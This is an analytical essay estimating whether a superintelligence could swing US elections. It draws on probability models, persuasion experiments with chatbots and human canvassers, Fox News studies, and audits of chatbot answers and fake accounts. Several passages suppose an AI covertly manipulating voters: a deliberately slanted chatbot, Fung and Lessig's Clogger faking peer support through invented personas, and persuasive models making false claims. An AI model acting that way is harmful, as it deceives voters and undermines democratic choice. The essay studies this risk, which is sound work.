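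If Gore instead starts with an even chance, a superintelligence that has to raise it to 0.9 must give him an expected lead of 1.28 standard deviations, the point at which Φ reaches 0.9. With s at three points, that is a lead of 3.8 points, or about 115,000 switches in Florida's electorate of almost six million. With s at five points, it is about 190,000 switches. Given the final count, 269 switches would have been enough, but a campaign that aimed for 269 in June would have left Gore's chance almost unchanged. Even 115,000 would be enough only if the campaign already knew that Florida would be decisive. Without that knowledge, it would have had to improve Gore's position by 3.8 points across the whole country, which would have required about two million switches.

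### The chance that one vote decides

The same model gives the chance that a single vote changes the result. In an even race with a standard deviation of three points, the final margin has about a 13% chance of falling within any one-point range near zero. One point in Florida in 2000 was about 60,000 votes, so the chance that one extra vote decides the state is 13% divided by 60,000, or roughly 1 in 450,000. The chance that it decides the presidency is smaller, because Florida's electors must also decide the national result.

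Political scientists have used state-by-state forecasts to estimate the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (1998), by Gelman, King and Boscardin, put the chance at about 1 in 10 million in a close national election such as 1992, with roughly a tenfold variation between states. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), by Gelman, Silver and Edlin, used forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. It put the chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

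These estimates are for single votes, but for small numbers of votes the chances roughly add up. At 1 in 10 million each, 10,000 extra votes have about a 0.1% chance of changing who becomes president. The 38,875 switches Clinton needed are equivalent to gaining 77,750 votes. If a campaign had gained that many votes, spread across those four states, in 2008, its chance of winning the presidency would have risen by somewhat less than one percentage point. That election was not expected to be close, and the same votes would have raised the chance more in a tighter race. Even so, much of the apparent effect of 38,875 switches comes from choosing their location after the count.

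### Where the model fails

A presidential election is decided by more than 50 separate margins, and the forecast errors in them are related. Suppose a candidate needs three states and has a 25% chance in each. The chance of winning all three would be under 2% (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25) if the states were independent, and 25% if they always moved together. The true chance is somewhere in between, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all voted for Trump in 2016, Biden in 2020 and Trump again in 2024. A forecast that treats them as independent will badly underestimate the trailing candidate's chance. It will also exaggerate how much safety a campaign gains by competing in several similar states, because a forecast that is wrong in one is probably wrong in the others.

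The bell curve may also make large surprises look too rare. With a standard deviation of three points, a candidate who is 12 points behind has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of winning. Statisticians often use distributions with "fatter tails", which put more probability on extreme results. One common choice, a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, raises that chance to about 1 in 400 with the same standard deviation. There have been too few presidential elections to tell which curve is right so far from the centre, so the model's exact probabilities for a race like 1984 are very unreliable. The choice of curve matters because electing a 1-in-400 candidate is much weaker evidence of skill than electing a 1-in-30,000 candidate.

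The expected margin m is an estimate. If its error has a standard deviation of four points, and the effect of later events is independent of that error and has a standard deviation of three, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or five points. The candidate who is two points behind then has a 0.34 chance of winning, not 0.25, and a four-point improvement raises it to 0.66, not 0.75. The odds ratio drops from about 9 to 3.6. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because an adviser can't know before the campaign how many voters its arguments will persuade. A superintelligence with better estimates could direct its effort more efficiently, but the estimates alone wouldn't reduce the candidate's deficit.

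## How far persuasion moves votes

Gore would have needed a net 1.9% of voters to switch to him to have a 90% chance of winning from an even start. Field experiments on real campaigns suggest that ordinary persuasion moves far fewer voters. Experiments with AI have found larger effects, but mostly on opinions about policy and among paid participants.

### Human campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 49 field experiments, which measure what real campaigns achieve during elections. Forty came from earlier research, and nine were new tests of doorstep conversations by Working America, a national canvassing organisation, in 2015 and 2016. In both sets, campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people supported in a general election. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for television and online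 advertising was also zero, though based on less evidence.

The old explanation for weak campaign effects, that each side's efforts cancel out the other's, can't account for these results. The campaign contacted individuals chosen at random, so the opposing campaign had no way of knowing whom to target in response.

Kalla and Broockman argue that a general election leaves little room for persuasion. By election day, voters have usually heard from the news most of what a campaign could tell them, and remember as much of it as they care to. Most also agree with their own party on the issues, so a new fact about a candidate seldom gives them a reason to abandon that party. A campaign can still try to make one issue seem more important than the rest, but this works poorly when voters can see a party label and hear the other side.

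If this is right, persuasion should work better where there is no party label, and campaign contact did have measurable effects in primaries and votes on ballot measures. Persuasion may therefore have been more effective in the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum than in an American presidential election, although reversing the result would also have required far more voters to switch sides.

Contact many months before a general election often shifted voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the shift faded before election day. The same methods used close to the vote usually had no effect even at first. An adviser who starts in June therefore risks making early gains that fade before the vote, or contacting voters too late to persuade them.

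Campaigns did sometimes win people over when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who would object to it. Working America ran large experiments early in the electoral cycle to find out which groups were persuadable, then concentrated on those groups. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. This result is probably the best support here for the view that a superintelligence could have made Gore president, because finding persuadable voters is a problem of inference. However, Working America found them by experiment after failing to predict who they would be, and the strategy worked only in some elections.

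These experiments also don't measure the effect of a candidate's positions, personal qualities or overall message. If a superintelligence had persuaded Gore to adopt a more popular platform, that could have moved many more votes than any number of phone calls.

An average of zero is also compatible with effects large enough to decide a very close election. Suppose an experiment compares the vote shares of two equal groups in an evenly divided electorate. Each group needs about 500,000 people before the standard error falls to 0.1 points, using the formula given earlier with s at 50 points. Interviewing people beforehand reduces that number, but no realistic experiment could detect the 0.005% shift that would have won Florida for Gore.

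Campaign advertisements have small effects in surveys. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned a new sample to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The average advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and stated vote by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on stated vote was too small to distinguish from zero.

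The 59 experiments also tested whether some combination of message, sender, audience and timing worked much better than the others. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. If matching the right words to the right voter made a large difference, some of these experiments should have shown it. But they tested only 49 advertisements, all made by professionals, which are a small part of what somebody could write.

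A field experiment in Florida estimated that online advertisements had a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. For *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) arranged for a Democratic-leaning group's advertisements to run on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen ZIP codes before the 2018 midterm elections. Users saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times and watched them to the end more than 100,000 times. Coppock and colleagues describe the estimate as reasonably precise.

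### Conversations with AI

Unlike an advertisement, a conversation can answer a voter's objections. The Harris and Trump experiment described earlier was part of a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, which used 12 language models and also covered elections in Canada and Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that this study did not directly test AI against campaign advertisements. Lin and colleagues took the effects of advertisements from earlier experiments with different participants and settings.

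Early direct comparisons found chatbots no more persuasive than videos or campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 people on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing in favour, some discussed the question with a chatbot, and a control group watched something unrelated. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.35 points after the video and 0.36 after the chat. A second experiment, with a newer model, three issues and ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, also found no advantage for the chatbot.

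By August 2025, newer models had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, conversations with four chatbots raised the share of people supporting the lower fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The gap was wider on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points against 5.9. The 5.9 figure is less reliable because the advertisement had displayed as a blank page, and the researchers substituted an estimate from their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot.

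Comparisons with skilled people are more relevant to superintelligence. In the 2026 British experiments in which AI beat elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested several other groups of people. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9, while AI moved them by about 13. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how the AI would have replied in their own past conversations. The debaters improved to 9.7 points, though the gain could have been chance, and AI still beat them by about four points.

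The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the version of the question set out earlier, the superintelligence has to use the media available in the 2000 election, so it would reach many voters by telephone. Listeners can't take in 294 words in a second. The experiments used text, so they don't establish how persuasive AI would be by voice. But if AI's advantage comes from volume, a current AI on the telephone might be about as persuasive as a very good human caller, and a superintelligence would need some other advantage to do better.

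In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 language models persuaded almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Differences in later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but that OpenAI had refined differently, differed by 3.5 points.

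The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Personal information made the chatbot only slightly more persuasive. In different versions, the chatbot was given the participant's starting opinion and reasons, or was trained on data that also included age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point. For current systems, these results are evidence against the common idea that a machine could achieve superhuman persuasion by studying each voter to find the argument that works on that person alone. A more capable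 system might make better use of the same information.

Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction, compared with 8.3 points for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants in the 2026 contest with human persuaders were poor at noticing false claims. Their feeling that the other side had lied had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation. In a presidential campaign, journalists and the opponent would also check the claims, so a strategy that depends on dubious facts would probably work less well than in a private chat.

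These results all concern opinions, but voting is an action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants, 14,779 in all, to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

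The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to get signatures. With so few versions, however, a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

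The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased petition signing mainly among those who did. Those existing supporters resemble a campaign's supporters who might not vote. Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns can raise turnout even when they can't change preferences, so a superintelligence might have done more for Gore by getting his supporters to vote than by arguing with Bush's. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended.

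### From the experiment to the electorate

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign usually has to find volunteers. Chen and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and, by the researchers' estimate, persuade 57,000 people. About a tenth of the 2016 electorate lived in the three states that decided the election, so roughly 6,000 of the persuaded people would live there, but Clinton needed 38,875 voters in those states to switch to her.

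The same study estimated the cost of each persuaded voter.

| Method | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta advertisement | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey platform | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $100 |

In the first row, "unpaid" means that participants were not paid, though the campaign still paid for the advertisement. The survey platform is the cheapest method, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 persuaded voters.

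The ranking depends on how much of each method's effect is assumed to carry over outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect would carry over to real viewers. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The calculation uses the most pessimistic answer, 1%, for advertisements but assumes that chatbots keep all of their effect. If both kept 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues state their assumptions openly, but their figures are weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

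Someone who changes their mind about college fees also won't necessarily change their vote. At $100 each, the 38,875 switches Clinton needed would have cost less than $4 million, which is very little for a presidential campaign. Her campaign may have missed an opportunity, but Kalla and Broockman's results favour the explanation that changing someone's vote for president is much harder than changing their opinion on a policy.

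Persuasion also wears off. Support for the lower college fees rose by about 13 percentage points after the chat or the video, but five weeks later about five points of that increase remained. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If opinions about candidates fade at the same rate as AI's effect did, a conversation in June would keep about a seventh of its effect by November.

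Stated voting intentions add another uncertainty, because people may tell a survey that they now prefer a candidate and then vote as they always have, or not vote at all. The Florida experiment on Facebook advertisements avoided this problem by using precinct results, but because ballots are secret, nobody could tell which individuals had changed their vote.

Voters may also resent a campaign that uses AI to talk to them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about a conversation planned by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the description mentioned a human or an AI, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. On a seven-point scale, people rated AI outreach as less acceptable than human outreach by 0.58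 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future contact from it.

But participants were just as willing to talk about politics with an AI as with a person. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking to an AI, so AI might reach some voters whom canvassers can't. Nobody in this experiment had an actual conversation, so it measured only reactions to the idea of one. The earlier American experiment on college fees compared a chatbot that identified itself as an AI with one that claimed to be human, and found no difference in persuasion. Together, these results suggest that distrust of AI would mainly damage the campaign's reputation and might not make the AI's arguments less persuasive. That damage could still lose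 the campaign votes among people who only read about the AI in the news.

Some campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite a news report and a case study by the vendor Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Convos has an interest in reporting a good result, so its case study is only a claim about the product until somebody tests it in a randomised experiment.

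### From conversations to votes

A simple calculation puts these losses together. Suppose a campaign gets 20% of voters into a conversation, a net 2% of those people switch to its candidate, and 40% of the switches last until election day:

0.20 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0016

So 0.16% of all voters switch, and the margin moves by 0.32 points. In Florida in 2000, about 9,500 voters would have switched, 35 times as many as Gore needed in the final count. But if he had started with a 50% chance of winning the state, and the result had been uncertain by three points, those switches would have raised his chance only to 54%.

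The 2% is a guess, and probably too high for a presidential election. The average advertisement in 2016 moved stated vote by 0.7 percentage points, and the average effect of campaign contact was zero. The AI experiments don't provide a better estimate because they measured changes on a rating scale rather than votes.

The next table changes the assumptions. The last column gives the candidate's chance of winning from an even start, with the same three-point uncertainty.

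| Assumptions | Reached | Switch | Lasting share | Change in margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 2% | 40% | 0.32 points | 0.54 |
| Response as low as on Meta | 0.9% | 2% | 40% | 0.01 points | 0.50 |
| Every voter takes part | 100% | 2% | 40% | 1.6 points | 0.70 |
| Switching at the rate for advertisements | 20% | 0.7% | 40% | 0.11 points | 0.51 |
| Five times as many switch | 20% | 10% | 40% | 1.6 points | 0.70 |
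| All conversations in June | 20% | 2% | 14% | 0.11 points | 0.51 |
| Nothing fades | 20% | 2% | 100% | 0.8 points | 0.61 |
| Large improvement in all three | 60% | 5% | 80% | 4.8 points | 0.95 |

Gore would have only a 70% chance of winning even if the superintelligence talked to every voter in the state. To give him a 90% chance through persuasiveness alone, with the other two factors as in the starting case, it would have to win over a net 24% of the people it talked to. Moderate gains in all three factors are more plausible, because their effects multiply.

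The multiplication assumes that the people a campaign reaches are as persuadable as everyone else, but someone who agrees to a long conversation about politics may already have firm opinions or may be unusually open to argument. When Chen and colleagues read the transcripts, people from the survey platform seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had come through Meta.

A superintelligence could hold enough conversations. The version described earlier can hold 10,000 at a time. If each lasts 14 minutes, the median in the British experiments, and it works ten hours a day, it can complete about 430,000 a day. It would reach a fifth of Florida's voters in three days and a fifth of the country's voters in about seven weeks. But most people would hang up. Better invitations might help, but judging by the Meta figures, the share of people who agree to talk would have to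 rise a great deal. Reaching people through the news, feeds and search results they already use would be a different kind of power.

A superintelligence might do more to raise the share of voters who switch. Working America needed large experiments to find its persuadable voters, and a system that could identify them from existing records, or from its first few thousand conversations, would waste much less effort on everyone else. Better targeting seems more likely to help than much greater eloquence, since current AI lost its advantage over good debaters when it had to write at their pace. These experiments can't show how much more persuasive than current AI a system could become.

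Making the effect last may be the hardest part. A machine could call the same people every few weeks, which human campaigns can't afford to do on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain an effect. Repeated calls would also give voters more chances to become annoyed, and people in both countries were more inclined to avoid a campaign after merely reading that it planned to use AI. The machine could instead save its conversations for the last week, when the effect has less time to fade, but Kalla and Broockman found in field experiments that persuasion in a general election has usually stopped working by then.

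## Control over what voters see and hear

Whoever controls a television network, a search engine or a social media feed can change what millions of people learn about politics without having to persuade them one at a time, and often without their noticing any attempt at persuasion. An owner can choose which news to run, reorder feeds and search results, change the answers chatbots give, or alter people's impression of what everyone else thinks. The most useful measurements of these effects come from cable television, beginning with the 2000 presidential election.

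### The arrival of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a 24-hour channel well to the right of the other main television news sources, in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, depending partly on when they signed a contract, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. Access to the channel was therefore close to randomly assigned. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that, between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in those that didn't. Before Fox News existed, the towns that later got it had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than the others.

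About 35% of households could watch Fox News in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that it shifted the national vote toward Bush by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. They thought this shift had probably decided the election. If Florida was typical, even the lower estimate means about 9,000 extra votes for Bush there, far more than his margin of 537.

The effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months, but the effect of Fox News did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, possibly because the channel broadcasts every day. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate elections, even though Fox News hardly covered most of those candidates. The channel therefore seems to have changed people's general political outlook and not just their opinion of Bush. Part of the gain came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic areas.

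DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated that the channel convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if a viewer is anyone who watched in the past week. The estimate is 11% to 28% if a viewer must have watched for at least half an hour at a stretch. The second range is higher because the same votes are divided by a smaller audience.

These results are less reliable than they look. An earlier draft of the study found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places the study had classed as lacking Fox News did have it. Using more accurate data, they revised the study's estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

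Martin and Yurukoglu also used a different source of chance variation. People watch a channel more when it has a low number in the cable lineup, and Fox News's number in each town depended largely on which positions were free when it arrived. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, or more than two hours a year. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. The same extra time watching MSNBC, a rival channel that later moved to the left, had no clear effect.

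To estimate what would have happened without Fox News, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people choose channels they agree with and then drift towards the views they hear. The next table converts their results, and the national estimate from the 2007 study, into changes in the margin, assuming that every point the Republicans gained was a point the Democrats lost. The last column gives the chance of winning a race that started even, with the same three-point uncertainty as before.

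| Estimate | Gain in Republican share | Change in margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2000 | 0.15 to 0.2 points | 0.3 to 0.4 points | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Martin and Yurukoglu, 2000 | 0.46 points | 0.9 points | 0.62 |
| Martin and Yurukoglu, 2004 | 3.59 points | 7.2 points | 0.99 |
| Martin and Yurukoglu, 2008 | 6.34 points | 12.7 points | over 0.99 |

The effect grows because the audience grew and the channel moved further to the right. If the 2004 figure is correct, Bush, who won the national vote that year by about 2.4 points, would have lost it by almost five without Fox News. That is possible, but the estimate requires a long extrapolation. Differences in channel position reveal the effect of watching a few minutes more or less, whereas without the channel its regular viewers would have lost hours of viewing a week and might have found similar opinions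 on the radio or online.

Even an owner with complete control over a channel faces a limit, because viewers can leave. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox News would have attracted its largest audience with a much more centrist slant than the one it had, so an owner who wants to move votes has to give up some viewers. The trade-off is less severe for someone who owns several channels. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, cable news would have far more influence over elections if ownership became more concentrated.

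### Feeds and the effects that spread

Search engines and social media feeds also rank material, and people see more of what is near the top. A company could therefore change what voters read without altering any articles. This may not change how they vote, and experiments with political advertising, one part of the feed, have found little effect. *Don't Panic Yet* describes one that removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers found no effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were very small.

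Advertisements are a small part of a feed and people know somebody paid for them, so these results may not apply to news or posts from friends. The experiments also changed only some people's feeds. If a platform changed every feed at once, people would hear about the new material from each other, journalists would report on it, and candidates would respond.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that seeing the new material moves a person's opinion by d points, and that each person also moves by a fraction r of the average movement among everyone else. If the whole electorate sees the material, the total movement T is

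T = d + rT, so T = d/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, opinion moves by 2d. An experiment on a few thousand people would find only d, because the opinions of their friends and colleagues wouldn't have changed. But opponents would also respond to a change that affected everyone. If they cancel a fraction c of the direct effect, the total becomes (1 − c)d/(1 − r). If r and c are both 0.5, the total is d, so the experiment happens to give the right answer. These values are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because that would require comparing many separate societies.

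Comparing towns with and without Fox News is a partial substitute, because it includes effects that spread through conversation between neighbours. But it misses national reactions. If Gore changed his speeches because of the channel's coverage, voters in every town heard the new speeches, so the comparison would not show their effect.

### Chatbots as a source of information

Chatbots are a newer source of election information. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. Many more see AI summaries in search results without asking for them.

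The Princeton researchers tested the answers ChatGPT gives to real users. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension send political questions through their own accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. The researchers then had two other AI models rate the political slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without telling them which answers had used the memory.

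With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This shift is small, and most of it would cancel out in the national vote because it goes in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. It might make each side more certain, but it would do little to change who wins. The researchers measured answers, so they don't know whether anyone voted differently.

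In a Princeton test, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users, more than a third of whom asked for help choosing a candidate. When users had explained their political views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79% of conversations, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did so in 40%. The Princeton test used fixed questions that mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants could talk for as long as they liked. The longer conversations are probably closer to how an undecided voter would use a chatbot.

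For a rough idea of what a deliberately slanted chatbot could do, suppose that every chatbot favoured one candidate and convinced 5% of the users who would otherwise have voted for the opponent. That is a middling rate by the broader measure for Fox News, though it may not carry over to chatbots. If 8% of voters used chatbots for the election, and half of those users supported the opponent, 0.2% of all voters would switch:

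0.08 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.002

The margin would move by 0.4 points, and the favoured candidate's chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%. If 40% of voters used chatbots, the margin would move by two points and the chance would rise to 75%. Control of every major chatbot could therefore matter a great deal in a close election, but only under the wider definition of use.

Such a slant would be hard to hide for long. With only 160 users, the Princeton researchers detected a difference of about 0.1 points on their seven-point scale. But their task was easier because they could compare answers with memory on and off. If both sets had leaned the same way, they would have needed an agreed standard of neutrality to measure the slant. They published their results on 18 November, two weeks after the vote. An audit like this can expose manipulation, but perhaps too late to change the result.

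The sources that chatbots cite can also change quickly. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about how to vote cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. About a week afterwards, none did. Outsiders can influence the sources too. Anonymous voter guides written by AI appeared in 7% of ChatGPT's election answers up to August and 18% in September, according to a study by the research project Caucus AI, reported in Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026). Groups on both the left and the right now study what chatbots tell voters about candidates, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), so a campaign that tried to shape the answers would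 have competition.

### Apparent public opinion

People also judge a candidate partly by what others seem to think. In *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American, Fung and Lessig imagine the campaign machine Clogger manipulating voters' social media groups so that family, neighbours and friends appear to support its candidate. AI makes this more plausible, because one system could write as thousands of invented people and keep their stories consistent for months.

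There were many fake accounts in 2026, but most of their posts reached few people. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six midterm races between late August and mid-October. It judged that inauthentic accounts wrote roughly one in nine of these posts, and one in four of the replies to two candidates for governor of Georgia. But real users received 99.8% of all views on X, according to UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Cyabra found no evidence that the fake accounts had changed any votes.

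CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reports a similar finding from another firm, Graphika, that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach real voters, though they can do more if a politician or influencer shares their material.

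These findings describe only the accounts that investigators caught. One account in Kansas posted 50 times a day. A superintelligence would presumably post less often and write less repetitively, so its accounts would be harder to find and might attract more readers. It would still need time to build an audience. A trusted false identity also becomes a serious liability once a journalist exposes it, and running more of them raises the chance of exposure.

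### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Predictions that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections were mostly wrong. A week before that year's US presidential election, TIME (2024) reported that political deepfakes, realistic fabricated images or recordings, had been only a small part of larger misinformation campaigns. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that this was predictable. AI makes misleading material cheaper to produce, but people already had more of it than they wanted. Most rely on a few sources they trust, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it fits their beliefs. Simon and Altay also cite a Democratic-aligned group's finding that campaign staff mainly used AI for routine work such as drafting emails. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* notes that AI does not make misinformation cheaper to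 distribute.

Campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May and at least 164 by September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By the last weekend of the campaign it had found almost 300, and CNA reports that spending on them had grown from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. These figures are probably too low, because many advertisements don't disclose that they used AI. Even so, $187 million is only about 1% of what the whole 2024 election cycle cost.

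More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton released several deepfake advertisements about James Talarico, and Talarico won. Strategists interviewed for Alabama Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements made little difference, partly because many were too absurd to believe. But in March, strategists and experts had told Reuters that such advertisements "appear to be effective", according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

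Neither opinion was based on an experiment on those campaigns. Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, so Republicans would probably have lost most of these elections even if the advertisements had gained them a percentage point. The advertisements may equally have put voters off and made the defeats worse. The midterms show that campaigns now use AI on a large scale, but they are very weak evidence of how many votes it changed.

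We can learn even less from them about a superintelligence. Most of Simon and Altay's argument concerns outsiders who have to compete for attention and lack the public's trust. Somebody who already controlled a trusted source would not have these problems. Simon and Altay accept that technology companies might manipulate their own systems for political reasons, but they expect the public to notice all but the subtlest attempts, and a backlash and legal action to follow. In a later article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon says he is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode trust in institutions, which could do great harm without changing who wins an election.

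### When both sides have a machine

Fung and Lessig expect Clogger to face a rival. If the Republicans used it, the Democrats would need a similar machine, which the essay calls Dogger, and neither side could safely stop using its own. They predict that the side with the more effective machine would win. They conclude that the election would no longer be democratic, because the winner would owe the victory to the machine rather than to any policy.

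This prediction holds only if the difference between the machines is larger than everything else that separates the candidates. Suppose Clogger alone would improve its candidate's margin by four points in an even race, raising the chance of winning to 91%. If Dogger takes back three of those points, the chance falls to 63%. If the machines are equally good, it returns to 50%. The economy, the candidates and chance events then decide the election much as they would have without any machines, though the campaign might be much worse for voters.

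Two equal machines could still help the weaker candidate by making the result less certain. A candidate who is two points behind, with the usual three-point uncertainty, has a 25% chance of winning. If the effect of each machine is uncertain by two points, and the two effects are independent, the total uncertainty rises to √(3² + 2² + 2²), or about 4.1 points. The candidate's chance rises to 31%, although the expected margin is still two points.

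Regulation could also reduce the advantage. Scientific American lists stronger privacy protection, which would leave the machine with less information about each voter, and labels on messages written by AI. One proposed label would show Clogger's estimate that the message will raise the voter's chance of supporting its candidate by 0.0002%. That number is only an illustration, but at that rate a campaign that sent every voter 1,000 messages would gain about 0.2 percentage points, if the effects added up and voters did not tire of the messages.

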